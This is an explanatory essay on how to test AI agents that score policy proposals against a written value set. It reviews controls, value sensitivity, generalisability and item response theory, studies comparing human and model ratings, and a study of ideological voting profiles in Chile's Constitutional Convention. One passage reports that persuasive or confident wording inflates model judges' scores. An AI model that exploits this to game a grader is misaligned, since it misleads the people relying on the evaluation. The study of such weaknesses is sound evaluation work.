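If an agent agrees with people equally well when it has no value set, the value set contributed nothing to the agreement. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models judge whether requests to a chatbot were safe, with and without a written definition of safety. Removing the definition changed their average accuracy by at most about 0.02. Comparing the models only with human labels would have suggested that they were following the definition, when it had little effect on their accuracy.

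The researchers then changed the definition. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made even neutral questions about sensitive topics unsafe. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. On one set of requests, the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed about 5%. Yet most of them made no mistakes with an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with classes 1 and 2, the models changed more than twice as many verdicts. They could follow a definition, but what they had already learned about safety interfered. Words such as "fairness" in a council's value set might cause the same problem, as might a model's default political stance. An evaluator can check for this by replacing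 each value's name with a neutral label and keeping its definition.

Reversing the value set's priorities is a harsher test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model judge answers to health questions against a criterion and then against its reverse. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. But the judge also kept its verdict in most cases when the researchers reversed the answer instead of the criterion, so it may have been poor at understanding the text. With policy proposals, not every score should flip, since a badly drafted bill may deserve low scores for both growth and the environment. The evaluator needs people's scores under both value sets to know how much change to expect.

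Another common control is to give the agent somebody else's value set, but the result depends on whose value set it is. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that sorted news articles into 15 categories using six other articles from the same user's history.

| What the model had to go on | Articles sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always choose the commonest category) | 47.6% |
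| A random user's history | 69.2% |
| No history, though trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% |
| No history, and trained without histories | 77.1% |
| Other users' articles, matched by topic | 78.4% |
| The user's own history | 79.4% |

The model's performance fell by 10.1 percentage points when the user's history was replaced with a random user's, but by only 0.9 points when the replacement was matched by topic. Most of the larger drop therefore came from the change of subject rather than the loss of information about the user. A council that replaced its transport priorities with a hospital's statement on patient care would likewise confuse the effect of a new subject with the effect of new priorities. A better substitute keeps the criteria, length and style of the original and changes only the priorities.

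Hiding the history from a model that had trained with histories also exaggerated their benefit, which measured 4.8 points instead of 2.3. For a prompted agent, the equivalent precaution is to write a complete prompt for the condition with no value set, instead of leaving a gap where the value set was. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models with matched prompts of this kind. Adding a respondent's demographic details did not clearly improve predictions of survey answers overall.

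Extra text might also change scores regardless of its content. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) controls for this with a description of skills, interests and career goals that is the same length as another profile. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), pairing one person's questions with another person's profile changed the rate at which models agreed inappropriately by 0.35 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

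The easiest control to beat is a rule that always gives the most common score, as agent C did by approving everything. A harder one gives each proposal the panel's average score across all value sets, as the agent with the 0.92 correlation did. An agent that can't beat this second rule gains no accuracy from reading the value set.

### Value sensitivity

Value sensitivity is how far an agent's scores change, in the right direction, when only the value set changes. For two proposals and two value sets, it is a difference of differences:

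contrast = (growth score of 1 − growth score of 2) − (environmental score of 1 − environmental score of 2).

For the panel's two informative proposals, this is (9 − 2) − (3 − 8) = 12. Two new agents, E and F, score the same proposals.

| Scorer | Growth: proposals 1, 2 | Environment: proposals 1, 2 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 9, 2 | 3, 8 | 12 |
| Agent E | 8, 3 | 4, 7 | 8 |
| Agent F | 7, 6 | 6, 5 | 0 |

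Agent E responds in the right direction but only two thirds as strongly as the panel. Agent F prefers proposal 1 by one point under both value sets, so its contrast is 0. Because it scores everything one point lower for the environment, it would look fully responsive if we only counted changed scores. The contrast removes both a proposal's general appeal and any tendency to score lower under one value set. An agent that swapped the two value sets would get −12, and one that exaggerated the difference between them could get as much as 20.

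Because the contrast combines four scores, it is noisier than any one of them. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the contrast's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging five runs reduces that to 0.9 points.

With more proposals and value sets, the evaluator can split each score into parts:

score = overall average + proposal effect + value-set effect + interaction + error.

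The proposal effect is a proposal's general appeal, and the value-set effect is general harshness or generosity under that value set. The interaction is the part of a value set's effect that is specific to one proposal, so it contains the value sensitivity. In the table, the interaction is ±3 points for the panel, ±2 for E and 0 for F, in each case a quarter of the contrast. Across all ten proposals, it accounts for only 15% of the variance in the panel's scores, because the eight uncontroversial proposals differ widely in general appeal. A small share for the agent therefore suggests failure only if the panel's share is larger. The share also doesn't show the direction of the effect, so the evaluator should check that the agent's interaction terms rise and fall with the panel's.

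This analysis requires at least two runs of each combination, because a single run can't separate the highest-order interaction from noise (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026). The choice of factors also matters. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), an assigned political persona explained up to 24.9% of the variance in models' stances, and each interaction explained less than 3%. Those interactions were between the persona and facts about the user. The analysis did not include the political items as a factor, so any effect of the persona on particular items is part of the 58–66% of variance left unexplained.

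An evaluator can test whether scores change in the right direction even when nobody has scored the proposals under both value sets. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, a model saw two descriptions of people's values and two sets of predicted ratings, and had to match each description to its ratings. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers used the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, so the test shows that large changes made sense, but not that the predictions changed enough.

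### Changes that should make no difference

An agent should also give the same score when nothing relevant has changed. The easiest check is to run it again on identical text, but rewording the proposal tests more. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, reworded 239 policy statements, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones, and asked four small models how far they agreed on a seven-point scale. They sampled 30 answers to each version and split the variance into differences between statements, between wordings, and between repeated answers, following *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025). If the variance is σ², two scores typically differ by √(2σ²). For one family of models, this typical difference was 0.5 to 1.2 points between wordings that meant the same and 0.2 to 0.4 points between repeated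 answers, so repetition alone would have made these models look far more stable than they were. Larger models were steadier, as they were on parliamentary motions in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026).

Two studies found very different effects when they reversed the order of answer options, partly because they averaged the changes differently. In *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, reversing the options changed average scores by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), reversing a five-point scale and rewording the question moved ratings of tweets by an average of 1.05 points. The first figure is like level error, in which upward and downward changes cancel, and the second is like MAE. An evaluator needs a figure like the second, because a council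 decides on proposals one at a time.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) combines these checks in a study of how models treat complaints written in different personas' styles. It rescored 1,000 identical texts to measure noise, tried all six orders of the options, and used two independent rewrites for each persona. It attributed an effect to the persona only if the effect appeared in both sets of rewrites. A test of value sets could similarly word each set in two ways and attribute an effect to the values only if it appeared with both wordings.

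Sponsors write their own proposals and want them to score well, so the effect of persuasive language needs a separate check. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), rewriting research papers in more confident language without changing their scientific content raised model reviewers' scores and often turned rejections into acceptances. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive phrases to wrong solutions to mathematics problems. All 14 models tested were susceptible, and even the most robust, GPT-4o, raised its scores by up to 4.2%. People respond to style too, so a human panel should score both plain and persuasive versions of a proposal to show how large a shift is normal.

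A sponsor's name can even make an agent seem to be applying values to a proposal when it is reacting to the sponsor. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) gave a model personas defined by their values and had it judge 1,075 posts by Spanish party leaders, both without an author and under each of three leaders' names. On a scale from −1 to 1, naming Sánchez or Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, and naming Abascal, who leads the radical-right party, lowered it by 0.19. Personas that placed themselves on the left penalised Abascal most, and those on the right penalised Sánchez most, although the prompts for judging posts never mentioned their left–right position. The text was the same under every name, so the values were affecting the scores through what the model associated with each politician. An evaluator should remove sponsors' names before measuring the contrast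 between value sets, or part of it may come from party loyalty.

### How each source of variation lowers reliability

Generalisability theory, a branch of the study of test scores, estimates how much each source of variation matters and how many prompts, models or runs would be enough. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to models that rate language learners' written requests. For proposals scored under one value set, the formula is

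G = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₚw/n_w + σ²ₚₘ/nₘ + σ²ₚwₘ/(n_w nₘ) + σ²ₑ/(n_w nₘ nᵣ)).

Here σ²ₚ is the variance between proposals. The next three variances measure how much the prompt's wording, the model, and their combination change the order of the proposals. The last is variation between runs, and each n is the number of wordings, models or runs averaged. Kishore's data are simulated, with variances of 1.089, 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108, so they illustrate the method but don't estimate any real model's error.

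| Wordings × models × runs | Scores per item | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a high Krippendorff's alpha, about 0.93, partly because the quirks of that model and prompt recur in every run and are counted as agreement. Counting them as error lowers reliability to 0.74, and using five runs barely improves it. If the council has a pass mark, differences in harshness between models and prompts also matter, and the reliability of a single score falls to 0.67.

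In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found a similar pattern with three real models that judged the safety of 141 chatbot replies. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and judges' disagreements about particular replies contributed 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but differences in how the judges responded to it added 12.4%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Prompting strategy also mattered little in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026). These studies varied the judge's instructions, while the experiment with policy statements varied the text being judged, so a council should test the effects of both.

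A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated models. Their average score still correlated with human scores at 0.88 and passed every check of reliability and agreement. Only regressing the gap between model and human scores on answer length revealed the bias.

An agent that ignores its value set can be just as reliable as one that follows it, because the formula treats all differences between proposals as signal. To find the reliability of value sensitivity, the evaluator should replace σ²ₚ with the variance of the interaction between proposals and value sets, and use error terms that describe how prompts, models and runs disturb that interaction. If the interaction variance is 0.2 and the errors are as large as Kishore's, reliability is 0.34 for a single score and 0.72 for four prompts and three models, compared with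 0.74 and 0.93 for the proposals themselves. Showing whether an agent follows its values may therefore require a much longer test than ranking proposals does.

### Separating severity from inconsistency

Item response theory, which examiners use to study test questions, can describe each scorer separately. Its graded response model gives the probability that a scorer awards a proposal at least k points:

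P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ))).

θ is how well the proposal fits the value set, on a scale where 0 is average. The threshold βₖ is the fit at which the scorer is as likely as not to give k or more, so a severe scorer has high thresholds. The discrimination α measures how sharply the scorer separates better proposals from worse ones.

| Scorer | α | Threshold for a 4 | Chance of 4 or more, average proposal (θ = 0) | Chance of 4 or more, good proposal (θ = 1) |
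|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| Severe | 2 | 1.5 | 5% | 27% |
| Inconsistent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 56% |

The severe and inconsistent scorers both often score the good proposal below 4, but lowering the pass mark would correct only the severe one. A low α, like a low R in the lens model, can also mean that a scorer is consistently judging something else. Agent F's lower scores under the environment value set would appear as higher thresholds for that set, with no change in which proposal fits better.

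*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* fitted this model to seven language models that rated texts and images. It added typos, line breaks or synonyms to the prompts and estimated α and the thresholds for each version. A language model passed a criterion if its scores meant nearly the same thing under every version and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflected real differences rather than uncertainty. No language model passed every criterion. GPT-4o passed six of the 14 criteria for text and none of the six for images. With any one prompt, all the language models reliably separated good images from bad ones, but small changes to the prompt altered what their scores meant.

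More detailed instructions generally made the scores less sensitive to such changes. A finer scale improved reliability. When GPT-4o rated how natural a conversation sounded, reliability rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve it further.

The paper compares models' estimates of quality with people's, because a model that never gives a 1 or a 2 has no thresholds for those scores. But it fits each model separately from the people, which can hide a difference in severity by shifting the zero point of the quality scale. An evaluator who wants to measure severity should fit the agent and the panel together, with one θ for each proposal under each value set, and compare their thresholds for the scores that both use.

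## Studies in which people and models rate the same texts for values

An ideal experiment would give people and an agent the same weighted set of values and the same policy proposals. The closest published studies do part of this by having people and models rate the same texts, usually for one value at a time, and comparing the results.

### How strongly a text expresses a value

The raters who disagreed about humility in a post on invisible disabilities took part in an experiment by Epstein and colleagues. Each of the 1,079 participants rated 30 posts from X, formerly Twitter, out of a pool of 5,211, and about six people rated each post. They scored how strongly each post expressed 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. The values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include caring, tradition, achievement and personal security.

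The researchers measured agreement between two people by calculating the rank correlation between their 19 ratings of the same post. They did the same for GPT-4o, first with instructions alone and then after fine-tuning (further training on examples). The examples were 600 posts on which raters had agreed most, labelled with the raters' average ratings. The researchers tested the models on other posts.

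| Compared with one person's ratings of a post | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions alone | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

Every row uses a single person as the reference, so the rows can be compared fairly. The fine-tuned model matched a person about as well as the average of eight or more other people did. It could match a person better than one other rater could because it had learned to predict the crowd's average, which is less noisy than one rater's answers. The last row also uses each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, chosen because people answer them differently.

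A council that only prompts a model should expect a result closer to the first row, where the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. To reproduce the fine-tuned result, the council would need hundreds of proposals that several people had already scored by its set of values.

All five correlations are low partly because of how the measure works. Most posts express few of the 19 values, so most ratings are 0. If two people each see one value faintly, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree on the other 17. If both see no values, the correlation is undefined and is left out of the average, even though they agree completely. Comparing the rows is therefore more informative than looking at any single figure.

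The fine-tuned model's ratings were also closer to the crowd's, with a mean absolute error of 0.763 points compared with 1.113 for a person. Some of this gap may come from rounding, because the researchers compared the model with the average of all raters, rounded to a whole number, but compared each person with the unrounded average of the others. If one of six raters gives a post 1 and the rest give 0, a model that answers 0 has no error, while a person who answers 0 has an error of 0.2. The gap also varied by value. For humility, the errors were 0.97 for the model and 1.62 for a person, but for personal security, where people's ratings were already close together, they were 0.40 and 0.41.

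Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used the same 19 values to rate advice written by a language model. In one check, 51 people each read ten pieces of advice and rated each piece for six values, on a scale from 1 to 6. These 3,060 ratings correlated at 0.48 with GPT-4o-mini's.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh call this agreement substantial because people agree only moderately in Epstein and colleagues' data. However, 0.48 and 0.201 aren't comparable, because the 0.48 pools ratings across many texts and values, and three of the six values for each text were deliberately irrelevant to it. A rater can raise the correlation considerably just by noticing which values are irrelevant. We could judge whether 0.48 is good only by comparing it with the correlation between two people rating the same advice.

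The same check suggests that human panels may respond only weakly to values. Half the advice came from a model instructed to favour two values. People rated those values 4.62 in that advice and 4.44 in ordinary advice, a difference of 0.19 points before rounding. They also gave the irrelevant values an average of 3.2, or "a little emphasis" on this scale. An agent that responds weakly may therefore match the panel.

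### Ratings compared with rankings

Some disagreement between scorers arises because they have no shared standard for what, say, a 7 for caring looks like. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested whether comparing texts avoids this problem. For each of Schwartz's values, they had several models score 10,000 texts from −10 to 10, with negative scores for texts that oppose the value. They also had models rank texts against one another, mostly in pairs, and converted the rankings into scores on the same scale.

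The conversion uses the Plackett–Luce model. For a pair of texts, it gives the probability that text i ranks above text j as

P(i above j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ),

where θ is how strongly a text expresses the value. A text that is one unit stronger should win 73% of comparisons. A program finds the values of θ that make the observed rankings most likely and then rescales them.

| | Direct ratings | Scores from rankings |
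|---|---|---|
| Texts that models disagree about whether to score above or below zero | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest model | 7.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Same sign as human labels | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Pairs in the same order as human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Averaging may explain part of the gain in stability, because each score from rankings combines several comparisons. But the scores also moved closer to human labels. The result fits the UK government's advice on human scorers, whose rankings are more repeatable than their direct ratings.

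Scores derived from rankings are hard for a council to combine in a weighted sum. Kim and colleagues fit each value separately, so a 6 for caring may not be as strong as a 6 for tradition, and adding the two would make little sense. Anchors, which are texts that already have scores, can help. Kim and colleagues score a new text by ranking it against them. A council could have its panel score a few dozen past proposals on each criterion and then have the agent place each new proposal among them.

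### A panel of two

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, show how much the choice of human raters can matter. They simulated about 1,200 people with values taken from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had them hold nearly 4,000 conversations. A language model then judged whether each simulated person expressed their assigned values, using two five-point scales, one from traditional to secular and one from concern with survival to self-expression.

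To choose the judge model, the researchers had two human annotators and two models assess the same 40 conversations. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the annotators at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 and GPT-5.2 at 0.10, so the researchers chose Gemini. But Gemini's alpha was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.35 with the other. The annotators came from different cultures and held different values.

Gemini looks like a good judge when compared with the first annotator but a poor one when compared with the second. Averaging the two doesn't show which comparison to trust, because a panel of two has no majority. Atif and colleagues don't report the alpha between the two annotators, which would have helped. An alpha of only 0.35 would make the second annotator the odd one out, while an alpha of 0.67 would mean that Gemini was further from the second annotator than the first annotator was. A third annotator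 would make it easier to tell an unusual annotator from an unusual model and would allow the leave-one-out tests described earlier, although the unusual annotator might still be the one who understood the values best.

The study's main finding is that more than half of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values from the start, but the choice of judge affects this figure. Someone who read the conversations as the second annotator did might have found a different share, and Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate.

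They also removed the biographical details from the prompts for 82 simulated people, leaving only the values. The share of GPT-4o's characters that clearly expressed their values rose from 44% to 71%. Part of the rise may come from the sample, since the 82, unlike the original 1,200, covered every combination of values evenly. But the result gives a council some reason to leave biographies out of a prompt meant to convey values.

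### Business proposals and policy documents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to policy scoring because its raters had to consider what a business proposal would do. Claude Opus 4.1, working either as a single agent or as a team of agents, wrote consultancy proposals for ten problems where the most profitable answer might harm people. In one problem, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Seven models scored the proposals' ethics from 1 to 7 under eight principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and the researchers averaged the seven scores.

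Lay raters judged 74 of the proposals on a four-level scale, from a serious violation to actively ethical. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.566 with the models' average. People and models both rated the teams' proposals as less ethical than the single agent's. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agent 0.72 and the teams 0.38, while the models gave them 0.85 and 0.42.

Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how well people agree with each other, and 0.566 could be anything from mediocre to nearly perfect. If two lay raters' scores would have correlated at 0.64, the highest correlation the models could be expected to reach would be 0.80, well above their result. If the raters' scores would have correlated at only 0.32, that limit would be 0.57, and the models would have reached it. The result is also for an average of seven models, whereas a council might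 use only one.

People and models didn't have quite the same instructions either. The raters' guide included a rule to judge what a proposal would do if a company carried it out, and to give no credit for cautious wording. The models' prompt had no such rule, so some of the disagreement may come from the instructions rather than from differences in how people and models understood the principles.

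Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler ran a much smaller test in 2023, with moral theories as the value sets. They proposed "automated parliaments", in which models representing different theories would negotiate an answer to a moral question, but they tested only the scoring step. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 example answers that people had scored by hand from 0 to 1 for deontology (which judges acts by duties), utilitarianism (by total welfare) and virtue ethics (by good character). On 20 new answers, the models' error was 57.3% lower than a baseline's.

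The baseline prompt called for a single score and included no examples, so the improvement could have come from the examples, from splitting the score by theory, or from both. Twenty items are too few to measure agreement well. If a test of that size found a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. The study had no second set of human scores, so the error in the hand-picked scores is unknown.

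*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, compares real policy documents on AI safety under 15 headings, such as data quality and international cooperation. Five models scored how similar two documents were under each heading, from 0 for mostly different to 5 for nearly identical. Three experts did the same for two pairs of documents, comparing the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with White House policies from 2023 and 2025.

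On average, a model's score differed from an expert's by between 1 and 2 points, more than the experts differed from each other. In the experts' published scores, two experts differed by about 0.6 points on the first pair of documents and 1.0 on the second, or 0.8 overall. The experts may have been unusually close, though, because they all worked from the same extracted passages and machine-written summaries.

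Semitsu and colleagues suggest that the models had neither a detailed rubric nor scored examples. If so, better instructions might close much of the gap. The published averages don't include the direction of each error, so they don't show whether adding a constant to the models' scores would also help. The task also differs from scoring by values, because two documents can be very similar and both fit a set of values badly.

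### Judging quality instead of values

In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers and four models rated 70 one-page research proposals for quality rather than values. Student teams had written the proposals on 20 questions about machine learning. The reviewers and models gave scores from 1 to 5 for novelty, feasibility, clarity, breadth, soundness and overall quality, and ranked the proposals that addressed the same question.

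| Judge, compared with the human panel's average | Mean absolute error | Level error | Rank correlation of scores | Pairs ranked in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 0.57 | not given | 0.58 | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | +0.23 | 0.42 | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | −0.83 | 0.46 | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | +0.03 | 0.39 | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | +0.34 | 0.28 | 59.8% |

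GPT-4.1 came closer to the panel's scores than a human reviewer did, but it was worse at ranking the proposals. Its scores were bunched together, which helped keep its errors small. The effect sizes Chen and colleagues report imply that its overall scores had a standard deviation of about 0.34, compared with 0.55 for the panel's averages. Claude had the largest error, but nearly all of it came from scoring consistently lower than the panel, which a council could correct by adding a constant to Claude's scores.

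The human baseline probably slightly overstates how closely a reviewer agrees with the panel, because the panel's average seems to include the reviewer's own scores. This makes GPT-4.1's smaller error more impressive and its weaker ordering less serious.

GPT-4.1 also scored proposals written with AI help 0.13 points higher on average than those written by people alone, while the human panel gave both groups the same average. This difference between the model and the panel falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). If it is real, drafting a proposal with a language model would give sponsors an advantage when an agent scores it, but not when people do.

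The correlations of 0.42 here and 0.566 for ethics don't show whether models judge values better than quality, because correlations depend on how much the proposals differ. The ethics proposals ranged from refusals of harmful requests to plans for steering poor households into long, expensive loans, so they were easy to put in order. Most of the student proposals were within about half a point of the panel's overall average of 3.4.

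Values can affect even a judgement of quality. In their second check, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 52 people rate the logic of 299 pieces of advice from 1 to 5, using the same rubric that a model used.

| Advice from | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with no information about the user's values | 4.10 | 3.97 | 0.13 |
| A model prompted with the user's most relevant values | 4.04 | 3.88 | 0.16 |
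| A model prompted in this way and also trained towards those values | 3.88 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

People and the model ranked the three kinds of advice in the same order, but the model scored all of them lower. The matching order is weak evidence of agreement, since two rankings of three items would match by chance one time in six. The gap between their scores also grows down the table, so adding a constant wouldn't correct the model's scores.

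Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model marked down advice based on self-interested values, despite instructions not to favour kind or conventional answers. Advice generated from prompts that differed only in the values they named scored 3.68 for values centred on the self and 3.86 for values centred on other people. Such a bias would matter to a council that ranks economic growth or personal liberty first among its values. But the self-interested advice could also have scored lower because it was less logical. Separate human ratings for the two kinds of advice would help to show which explanation is right.

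The model and a person agreed on single pieces of advice at a weighted kappa of 0.21, compared with 0.10 between two people. Both figures are so low that the model's higher agreement is not much of an achievement.

### Whether the raters understood the values

Unlike comparisons with elections or recorded votes, controlled studies let the evaluator choose the texts and the question, so people and models can work from the same information, and party loyalty or bargaining is less likely to affect the answers. But this helps only if the people understand the values they are applying.

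Epstein and colleagues trained and tested their raters more carefully than most. Raters practiced on four posts, then rated four more that had clear answers, and anyone who got fewer than two right was excluded. The test was still easy to pass. If a guess had an even chance of being right, someone who guessed every answer would pass 69% of the time.

The raters' own values also seem to have affected which values they saw in the posts. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether they found it in a post. Republicans were more likely than others to see humility and concern for nature. A panel's average therefore depends partly on who is on the panel, and a model trained to match that average will learn the panel's leanings along with the meaning of the values.

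A council can check whether the panel has understood the value set by scoring some of the proposals itself. If the panel's average is far from the council's scores, either the panel has misread the value set or the council has written it badly. In both cases, close agreement with the panel would be weak evidence that an agent scores proposals well. Test proposals with an obvious score under the value set would help identify raters who haven't understood it.

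Most of these studies also ask raters what a text expresses, which is easier to judge than what a policy would do. A bill that praises clean air expresses concern for the environment even if it would barely cut emissions. Shen and colleagues' raters did have to consider consequences, but none of the studies gave raters numerical weights to apply. The studies therefore provide evidence about the ratings that go into a weighted sum, but little about whether an agent follows the weights.

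## Ideological profiles applied to 4,609 votes in Chile's Constitutional Convention

Chileans elected a Constitutional Convention in 2021 to draft a new constitution, and rejected the draft in a referendum the following year. In *Building an Archetype* (Chumacero, 2026), a human expert and five language models worked out how people of different ideologies should have voted on the proposals in the Convention's 4,609 recorded votes. This task is closer to policy scoring than those in the annotation studies, because it applies stated values to real proposals.

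### Eight written ideologies

The models' value sets are short definitions of eight ideologies: communist, socialist, social democrat, liberal, conservative, libertarian, left-wing and right-wing. Each definition covers economics, social questions and law. The libertarian, for example, wants a completely free market, broad individual liberties, and a government that only protects life, liberty and property. None of the definitions assigns weights to its values, so a scorer has to decide how a conservative should judge a proposal that lowers taxes but conflicts with traditional values.

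The models were Grok 4, Gemini 3.5, Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT 5.5 and Microsoft's Copilot. They read the proposals in Spanish, as the voting minutes described them, and gave one of three answers for each ideology: 1 for approve, 0 for reject, and 2 if the proposal was too vague to judge, irrelevant to the ideology, or neither favored nor opposed by it. Some entries in the minutes give only an amendment number, and each model found only about half of the proposals clear and substantive enough to classify by subject. An ideology's profile is the list of votes a scorer gives it.

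The human expert kept only the 1,452 proposals on which the left and the right should vote differently, and recorded how the right should vote on each. The expert's Left profile is the reverse of those votes.

Chumacero withheld the members' names, parties and votes from all the scorers. But the Convention was major news, and models released years later may have been trained on text that reported which side supported which articles. An expert on Chilean politics would have a similar advantage.

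### Affinity and the rule for informative proposals

Affinity is the share of votes on which a member and a profile agree:

affinity = (votes on which they agree) / (votes on which both have a yes or a no).

A member who agrees with the Right profile on 700 of 1,000 such votes has an affinity of 0.70 with it. Abstentions and absences don't count.

Chumacero then compared members' affinities with their positions on a left–right line. Two standard statistical methods, W-NOMINATE and IDEAL, estimate these positions from the votes alone, by placing members who vote alike close together. They put the members in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.997, so Chumacero combined their estimates. If the profiles are sensible, members further to the right should have a higher affinity with a Right profile (a positive correlation) and a lower affinity with a Left profile (a negative correlation).

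Chumacero made this comparison first on all the proposals a model had classified, and then only on the informative ones. If n profiles have a yes or a no on a proposal and y of them approve it, the smaller side has

D = min(y, n − y)

profiles. A proposal is informative if D is at least 2, so a split of six to two counts and a split of seven to one does not.

| Scorer | Proposals classified | Informative proposals | Right profile, all classified | Right profile, informative | Left profile, all classified | Left profile, informative |
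|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | 1,452 | – | 0.884 | – | −0.884 |
| ChatGPT | 2,457 | 1,874 | 0.822 | 0.867 | −0.921 | −0.926 |
| Claude | 2,469 | 1,260 | 0.513 | 0.878 | −0.915 | −0.936 |
| Copilot | 2,484 | 2,103 | 0.694 | 0.820 | −0.917 | −0.911 |
| Gemini | 2,252 | 1,525 | 0.807 | 0.873 | −0.922 | −0.931 |
| Grok | 2,612 | 1,195 | −0.589 | 0.868 | −0.922 | −0.947 |

The Left profiles did well on both sets of proposals. The Right profiles varied widely on all classified proposals, and left-wing members tended to agree with Grok's Right profile more than right-wing members did. On informative proposals, every model's Right profile came close to the human expert's. Chumacero concludes that proposals clear enough to classify are useful for this purpose only if they also separate the ideologies.

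### How the rule can remove a model's mistakes

An invented example shows how a Right profile can end up backwards. Suppose a model classifies 100 proposals. It predicts that all eight ideologies would approve 55, and that the left and the right would split on the other 45.

| Agreement with the Right profile | Left-wing member | Right-wing member |
|---|---|---|
| 55 proposals with no predicted split | 50 | 20 |
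| 45 proposals with a predicted split | 10 | 35 |
| Affinity on all 100 | 60% | 55% |
| Affinity on the 45 informative ones | 22% | 78% |

The order is wrong when all 100 proposals are counted because the two members disagreed on many of the 55 that the model predicted would be uncontroversial. If they had voted the same way on those 55, the proposals would have added equally to both totals and left the order unchanged. Similarly, real members must have divided along left–right lines on many proposals where Grok predicted that almost every ideology would vote the same way.

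Chumacero also found that, on the same proposals Grok classified, members' agreement with the most right-wing member's votes correlated with their positions at 0.911. Those votes contained plenty of information about left and right, but Grok's Right profile didn't capture it.

The rule therefore removes some of a model's mistakes along with the truly uninformative proposals. If a model wrongly predicts that conservatives will support a left-wing article, it also predicts no split, so the rule drops the article from the test. The rule removed 54% of the classified proposals for Grok and 49% for Claude, the two models whose Right profiles had done worst, and between 15% and 32% for the other three.

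A council can't discard the proposals its agent misreads, so it needs a test on proposals the agent didn't choose. With five models, the evaluator could test each one on the proposals that at least three of the other four found informative, and count it as a mistake when the model fails to predict a split. The human expert's result of 0.884 has the same weakness as the models' results, because the expert also chose which proposals to keep.

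### Members who voted for other reasons

Some of Grok's apparent mistakes may have been correct applications of the definition. A conservative might reasonably approve an article that right-wing members rejected for tactical reasons. *Ordenamiento ideológico en la Convención Constitucional chilena* (Fábrega, 2022) estimated members' ideologies from only the first month of votes, when a simple majority decided and members had little scope for strategy. Fábrega argues that later votes also reflect strategic calculation and pressure from members' groups.

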